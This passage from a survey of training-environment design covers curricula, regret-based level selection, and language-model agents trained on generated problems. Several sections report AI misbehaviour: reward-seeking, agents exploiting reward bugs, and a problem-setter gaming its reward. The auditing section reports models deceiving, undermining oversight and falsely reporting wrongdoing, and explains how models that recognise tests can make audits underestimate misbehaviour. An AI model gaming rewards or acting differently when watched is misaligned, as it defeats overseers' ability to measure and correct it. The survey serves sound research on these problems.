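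Suppose the student now opens one chest every time on a separating level and has never opened more there. Ignoring discounting, its sampled regret is 0, although its true regret is about 2 if all three chests are within reach. On a second level, with ten chests, it might average two and have once opened three, giving a sampled regret of 1. The buffer will keep the second level and drop the first, which could correct the student's goal. ACCEL then makes the error worse by producing more levels like the second. With exact regret, ACCEL learned the right goal in this world at every positive share.

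Learnability might not help either, because it is zero on any level where the mouse never reaches the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability. They trained agents against a worst-case adversary, and those agents performed poorly on levels of every kind.

### If no separating level is ever sampled

At α = 0, neither randomisation nor robust replay ever produces a separating level. Whether ACCEL does depends on what its edits can change. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls and the mouse's starting cell but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make many variations of an existing separating level but could not create the first one.

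The researchers compared this with three other sets of edits, always making 12 changes to a level:

| Edits | Effect |
|---|---|
| Never change the type of level (main experiments) | Separating levels multiply, but only if sampling supplies one |
| The last edit redraws the type, making it separating with probability α | Worse than the main version |
| Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of redrawing the type in this way | Between the two versions above |
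| The last edit ignores α, for example by moving the cheese to a random cell | The buffer fills with separating levels even at α = 0 |

At α = 0.001, redrawing the type turns 999 out of 1,000 edited copies of a separating level back into ordinary levels. The main version keeps the rare feature and varies the rest of the maze, so one separating level can supply many training levels.

With unrestricted edits, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the original sampler had never produced a separating level, where the cheese is away from the corner. The designer did not have to know that the mouse might learn to seek the corner, but did have to let the edits move the cheese. If the simulator always puts the cheese in the corner, there are no separating levels, and a corner-seeking mouse satisfies minimax regret because it has zero regret on every level.

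The other assumption is that the reward is correct on the separating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. For instance, a developer who has only seen cheese in the corner might have programmed the simulator to reward the mouse for reaching the corner. Moving the cheese would then not correct the mouse, because it would still get the full reward.

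### Varied training and reward-seeking

A related problem, raised in research on language models, is an agent that learns to pursue the reward itself. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a reward seeker as a model that comes to care about whatever produces its reward, such as an automatic grader, instead of the intended task.

An agent can acquire traits that are not part of its reward function. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. In its toy experiment, the reward depended on an action's hidden quality, and a separate trait was only correlated with that quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The mouse's habit of going to the corner can become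 more common in the same way, because in training it nearly always accompanies reaching the cheese.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make particular traits more or less common. A separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

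Variety could have this effect because it leaves fewer training updates for each environment. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 updates equally among the environments. A skill that helps in only one environment gets 1,000 updates if there are ten environments, but only 10 updates if there are 1,000 environments. A strategy that earns reward everywhere can gain from all 10,000 updates in both cases, so it can overtake the specialised skills even if the model hardly ever used it at first. Working out what the grader will reward is such a strategy, since every environment has a reward.

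In *Physics of RL*, adding enough variety made reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even when it was much less likely at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line when starting probability and variety were both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting probability required multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

The argument shows that reward-seeking has an advantage over narrow skills, but not that it has an advantage over pursuing the intended goal. Reading the instructions carefully and following them also works across environments, as does arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking. Varying the environments does not by itself determine which of these general strategies the agent learns.

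The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of its reinforcement learning and taught them that the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as the users, preferred something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That replication was a course project on a single model family, so it limits how widely the original result applies but doesn't overturn it. Both experiments compared stages of training rather than narrow and varied training, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

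### Do the two results conflict?

In the grid worlds, going to the cheese works on every solvable level, while going to the corner works only when the cheese is there. The theorem and the prediction therefore both imply that adding levels with the cheese elsewhere favours the intended goal.

They also agree about a reward seeker in a level space where the reward is always correct. The reward seeker earns as much as an agent that pursues the intended goal, so its regret is equally low and minimax regret does not favour either agent. The theorem guarantees how much true reward the policy will collect within the level space, but not that it collects the reward for the intended reason or will behave well once the reward is wrong.

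If the reward is faulty, the generator can train the agent to exploit the fault. Suppose a bug in the maze simulator also rewards the mouse for stepping on a certain switch. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese but not the switch, a mouse that wants only cheese gets a return of 0, while the best achievable return is 1. The bug raises the maze's regret from 0 to 1, so an ideal regret-maximising generator that would otherwise ignore this maze will select it and train the mouse to use the switch.

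Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will make better adversaries and so find rare separating levels more reliably, but a better adversary would also find errors in the reward more reliably. To tell a reward seeker from an agent with the intended goal, a developer needs levels on which the recorded reward and the desired outcome differ, and a separate way to judge the outcome, such as checking whether the mouse has the cheese. Those levels are useful for testing a finished agent, but training on them before correcting the reward would teach the agent to exploit the error.

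## Generated worlds and language-model agents

So far, most levels have been lists of settings, such as wall positions or terrain parameters. Newer generators vary the agent's instructions, write environments as program code or produce them with a neural network. For an agent built on a language model, a level may be a mathematics problem, a set of software tools or a whole conversation. These larger level spaces contain many more useful levels, but random samples from them are often broken, impossible or pointless. Developers also usually have no equivalent of the shortest-path program that checks whether a maze can be solved.

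### Choosing instructions and surroundings together

ATLAS, the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, picks a task and a level as a pair. The levels are grids with up to six rooms containing coloured keys, balls, squares and doors. The tasks are instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". ATLAS represents each instruction as a reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages with arrows for the events that move the student from one stage to another. The student receives the diagram along with its view of the grid and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the final stage.

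The method applies robust PLR or ACCEL to these pairs, scoring each by estimated regret. It draws the task and the level independently. The ACCEL version also makes 7 to 10 random edits to a stored pair, such as moving a key or adding a stage to the instruction. The method does not check directly whether a pair is solvable, but impossible pairs tend to get low scores and drop out of the buffer.

Only 2.7% of the random pairs were solvable, but the solvable share of the buffer rose to nearly 100% during training. Students trained with ACCEL or robust PLR solved about 90% of 150 hand-designed problems. Students trained on random pairs solved almost nothing. The evaluation also included CVaR on a large random sample, which makes this one of the few studies here with direct evidence of robustness. ACCEL and robust PLR performed equally well on average, but ACCEL did better on the worst problems.

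That advantage depended on how many of the random pairs were unsolvable. When the researchers built each instruction only from objects present in the level, 83.4% of random pairs were solvable, and students trained on them matched the other students on both the hand-designed problems and CVaR. A developer who can improve the sampler in this way may not need a curriculum.

Larger changes also worked better than small ones. Limiting ACCEL to one edit at a time reduced performance by about 40%, and a limit of three edits reduced it by about 15%. A change to the instruction may need a matching change to the level before the pair is useful.

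### Environments written as code

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used a language model to write training levels for the survival game Craftax. Their method, DiCode, repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored level that the student solves at least half the time, favouring high learnability. Skip it if the student already solves any of its variants at least a quarter of the time.
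2. Give the language model a description of that level and the student's success rates, both there and in the full game. The language model describes a new level in ordinary language.
3. Have the language model turn the description into Python code that sets the starting world, some of the game's rules and a goal.
4. Run the code briefly, and discard it if it does not compile or it crashes. About 60% of the programs pass.
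5. Train on a mixture of new levels, stored levels and the full game, which always gets 20% of the simulation.

One early level supplied a crafting table, a furnace and enough iron and coal to make armour. After the student had learned to use these items, the language model wrote a version without them, so the student had to find or build them.

Step 4 checks only that the code runs, so a level with an unreachable goal passes. Its learnability is zero, but this becomes clear only after the student has spent time on it. Even a reachable goal can look too hard if the student ignores it and collects easy rewards instead. The researchers therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the student's average return in the full game.

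They tested the finished students on 1,024 unseen worlds:

| Training | Mean return |
|---|---|
| DiCode | 48.6 |
| DiCode, stored level picked at random in step 1 | 46.4 |
| DiCode with a much smaller language model | 44.4 |
| DiCode, language model sets only the goal | 42.8 |
| DiCode, language model sees neither a stored level nor the student's results | 41.1 |
| PPO on random worlds from the ordinary game | 41.6 |

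DiCode's return was 17% higher than PPO's on random worlds, the strongest of the other methods, ahead of PLR and SFL. When the language model had no information about the student, its levels were no better than the ordinary game, so writing varied code was not enough. The comparison with PLR and SFL also mixes two advantages, because those methods could choose only the terrain, while DiCode could change the rules and the starting equipment.

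The gain is in average return, and the study includes no measure of performance in the worst worlds. However, DiCode's students did learn new skills. They defeated a gnome warrior, a late-game enemy, in 15% of episodes, while the other methods' students never did. All methods had 2 billion simulation steps, but a DiCode run took about 32 hours, compared with 9 for PPO, and used four more graphics processors for the language model. Mitsides and colleagues did not test PPO with the same computing time.

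### Learned simulators

DiCode still relies on the game's own program to simulate what happens. A world model replaces that program with a neural network that predicts the next observation from recent observations and actions. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used a world model to train students for seven Procgen games without letting them play the games. Their data consisted of a million recorded steps per game, collected on 200 levels by players ranging from expert to random.

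1. Train a diffusion model to predict the next image from the last four images and actions, and a second network to predict rewards and the end of the episode. Then freeze both.
2. Half the time, pick a random starting point from the recordings and a random episode length. Let the student play inside the world model and train on the result.
3. Score the episode with a version of positive value loss, and store the starting point and length.
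4. The rest of the time, replay stored starting points, favouring those with high scores.

In all seven games, students trained this way scored higher on unseen levels of the real game than students trained from random starting points. The gain ranged from 16% in CoinRun (6.20 against 5.36) to 41% in Jumper (5.78 against 4.11). These are mean returns over three training runs, so they show better average transfer but don't measure rare failures.

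The method does not check that imagined events obey the rules of the game. Its score could even favour the world model's mistakes, because a wrongly predicted reward looks like an unexpectedly good result. Güzel and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging several reward predictors, but averaging cannot remove an error that all the predictors share. A hazard missing from the recordings is also unlikely to appear in the imagined episodes.

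Similar simulators exist for text. *False Prophets* (2026), a study of the security of world models, describes Qwen-AgentWorld, which appeared in June 2026 and simulates seven kinds of computer work. When an agent enters a command, Qwen-AgentWorld predicts what the terminal would print. A mistaken command cannot damage anything, but the agent may learn from output that no real computer would produce.

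### Randomising an agent's tools

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a search function or a calendar. Benchmarks usually give them clear requests and working tools. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between these tests and real use as a version of the gap between a simulator and a real robot. They took 199 tasks from existing benchmarks and changed them in 22 ways, each based on a documented software failure or a published study.

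They then applied domain randomisation. An existing recipe trains a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on 4,000 clean examples. The researchers replaced these with examples that they had altered in one of 16 ways, chosen uniformly, and kept the rest of the recipe. They left out failing tools, because those errors occur only when a tool runs. The table compares the accuracy of the two trained models:

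| Test | Example | Clean training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tasks | – | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy text | Typing errors in the request | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Distractor tools | A wrong tool with the same name as the right one | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading tool information | A wrong tool whose name suggests that it is fast or cheap | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Failing tools | The first call returns a time-out message | 32.3% | 41.2% |
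| All altered tasks | – | 40.4% | 46.3% |

This is a measured gain in robustness, since accuracy on altered tasks rose by about six points, while the difference on unchanged tasks was well within the margin of error. The gain was uneven, because training on distractor tools did not improve accuracy on tasks with distractor tools. The limit there may have been the model's ability rather than its training data.

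The improvement on failing tools is the most interesting result because neither model had trained on them. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to persistence. Failures fell from 808 to 702, and cases where the model gave up without a second call fell from 380 to about 240. However, the benchmark gives full credit for repeating the correct call even after an authorisation error, which a repeated call often wouldn't fix in practice.

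Training only on noisy text and distractors transferred less well to problems with misleading tool information, raising accuracy on them from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%, so most of the gain required training on that kind of problem.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. Of the 21 models tested, one with 32 billion parameters lost 40 points when tools failed, while an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 30. The set did not include the strongest models of late 2026. The study covers single requests with one alteration each, so it does not measure how an agent copes with several problems at once or over a long job. The researchers trained one model on fully randomised data, and their error margins exclude variation between training runs.

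### Choosing problems that the model sometimes solves

Much reinforcement learning for language models uses questions whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

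With eight answers per question, a question that the model solves 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers. The chance is 99% at a success rate of 50%, and 57% at 90%. This is the practical argument for choosing questions by learnability.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound. Under certain assumptions, the improvement from one small training step is at most the question's learnability multiplied by another factor. Low learnability therefore limits the improvement, though a highly learnable question may still produce none. One version of GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores, which removes the dependence on learnability.

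LILO draws at least four times as many questions as it needs, has the model try each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest learnability. Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, it raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points over the usual sampling. It matched the usual method's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps, but the extra attempts make each step slower. With PPO on a set of competition problems, LILO needed 2.5 times fewer steps, but each took 280 seconds instead of 220, so training was about twice as fast. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses the same learnability score to select mathematics problems that it evolves during training.

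A fixed set of questions eventually runs out of useful ones. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses programs that generate new problems from adjustable settings, such as the number of dice and the number of faces in a probability question. The method stores settings in a buffer, replays those with high regret, changes one feature of a stored setting at a time, and sometimes adds a random setting. The regret of a problem is 1 minus the model's success rate if the model solved it at least once, and 0 otherwise. GRPO already produces the answers used to calculate regret, so scoring requires no extra attempts.

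The table gives accuracy on settings that the researchers had kept out of training, averaged over four training runs. The uniform and PLR columns are for training on a fixed collection of settings:

| Task | New random settings | Uniform | PLR | Frontier Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | 44.7% | 44.2% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| Sokoban | 37.6% | 39.5% | 41.1% | 45.2% |
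| Decimal arithmetic | 31.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 34.7% |
| Dice probabilities | 23.4% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 71.8% |
| Largest island in a grid | 45.2% | 45.3% | 52.0% | 73.7% |

Training ran for 500 steps on the last two tasks and 200 on the others. On dice, the other methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, while Frontier Learning kept improving to the end. PLR used the same regret score but did no better than uniform sampling, because the agent had little left to learn from the fixed collection. PLR's accuracy rose to 62.5% when it could edit its settings, but only to 33.5% when it could add random settings instead.

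Frontier Learning's higher average is evidence of better worst-case performance on dice problems, but not on decimal arithmetic or Sokoban. It solved 73% of the hard dice problems and 21% of the hardest group, while the standard alternatives solved less than 5.5% of each. On hard decimal arithmetic problems, all methods performed about equally, and in Sokoban the largest gain came on easier problems.

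Evidence on simply ordering problems from easy to hard is mixed. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones when its success rate passed 70%. It learned faster than a model trained on all lengths equally and did better even on the longest words. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that the amount of training needed grew as a power of the number of reasoning steps. The exponent was 1.33 for a gradual curriculum, 1.70 for uniform sampling and 2.36 for training only on the hardest problems. Doubling the number of steps would multiply the training needed by about 2.5, 3.2 and 5.1 respectively.

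*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), by contrast, found that easy-to-hard ordering had no consistent advantage over random order in deductive reasoning, across several datasets and model families. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) concluded that the order of problems affects which skills a model retains but cannot make up for kinds of problem missing from training. These results do not contradict LILO or Frontier Learning, which choose problems by the model's current success rate rather than in a preset order.

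According to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), adding harder problems nearly always helped as long as the model occasionally solved them. Training on persistently unsolved problems had unstable effects, sometimes helping and sometimes not.

### Letting a model set the problems

In self-play for language models, one model sets problems and another solves them, or a single model does both. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes R-Zero and Absolute Zero, which start without human-written tasks, and Agent0, which extends the approach to agents that use tools.

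The problem-setter often gets more reward when the solver does worse, so, like a worst-case adversary, it has an incentive to set impossible problems. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied what keeps such a system stable. The problem-setter in this study wrote short Python programs, and the solver had to predict their output. A check admitted a program to training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice, which ensured that the problem had a definite answer.

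With the check, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when it was rewarded for agreeing with its own other answers rather than for being correct. Without the check, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested. The solver rewarded for agreement learned to give consistent but wrong answers. When the reward was for correctness, too many of the programs gave output that varied from run to run, so the reward became uninformative.

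Admitting 5% of the programs that had failed the check widened the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on test problems did not drop noticeably until a much larger share was admitted, so a developer who watches only test scores could miss the early signs of collapse.

A problem can pass such a check and still be useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. Lean can reject a wrong proof, but it provides no quick way to find out whether a new statement has a proof. For each theorem that the solver had not yet proved, the problem-setter wrote a simpler, related statement. The problem-setter received no reward if the solver never proved the new statement, or if the statement was among the easiest 30% for the solver.

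Over a long run, the problem-setter learned to earn this reward with long, artificial statements, more than 80% of which ended in the form "A or B". The researchers prevented this collapse by adding a third model, the guide, which scored each statement for relevance and clarity, and multiplying the reward by that score. From a curve fitted to the results, they estimated that the share of theorems solved would eventually be 7% higher than with the best ordinary reinforcement learning.

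Variety is also hard to measure, because two problems can use different words but need the same reasoning. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this the "diversity illusion" and identifies it as a major cause of collapse. Its method penalises problems that resemble earlier ones, comparing them by the skills they require. It makes this comparison by translating each problem into code, which may not work for subjects that are hard to formalise.

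These results don't yet show that self-play removes rare failures, because Pu and colleagues measured average accuracy, and Bailey and colleagues counted how many theorems in a fixed training set their model had solved.

### Automated auditing as failure search

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* treats a prompt that makes a language model behave unsafely as the counterpart of a level that makes a game-playing agent fail. Automated auditing extends this idea from single prompts to whole scenarios. One model writes the setting, plays the users and invents the results of the target model's tool calls. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for misbehaviour such as deception. In the notation of failure search, the target is the frozen policy π, the scenario is the level θ and the judge's score is d(π, θ).

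Anthropic released an open-source auditing tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. In a trial on 14 models with 111 starting instructions, it led some models to deceive, try to undermine oversight and cooperate with harmful requests. Some also tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. They may have been responding more to a familiar story pattern than to actual harm.

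As in other failure searches, a scenario should be plausible and leave the target an acceptable way to respond. No program can check either condition, so developers rely on people or other language models to judge them.

The judge's mistakes matter most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that 1 transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, and that the judge flags all of these but also 1% of harmless transcripts. In 10,000 transcripts, it will flag about 10 real cases and 100 false ones. A search that keeps the highest-scoring scenarios will collect both, so a person has to read the transcripts it keeps. As with any guided search, the raw failure rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

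Language models can also recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may do better.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an audit will underestimate how often it misbehaves. For example, a model might misbehave in 2% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the audit's scenarios, its measured rate is 0.4%. A second model that misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises only half of the scenarios would have a measured rate of 1% and look more than twice as dangerous.

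A model trained on the failures that an audit finds may learn to recognise the auditor's style instead of changing its behaviour elsewhere. Scenarios built from real tool output are harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. A developer can also compare the model's behaviour in audits with records of actual use, although rare misbehaviour may not appear in those records.
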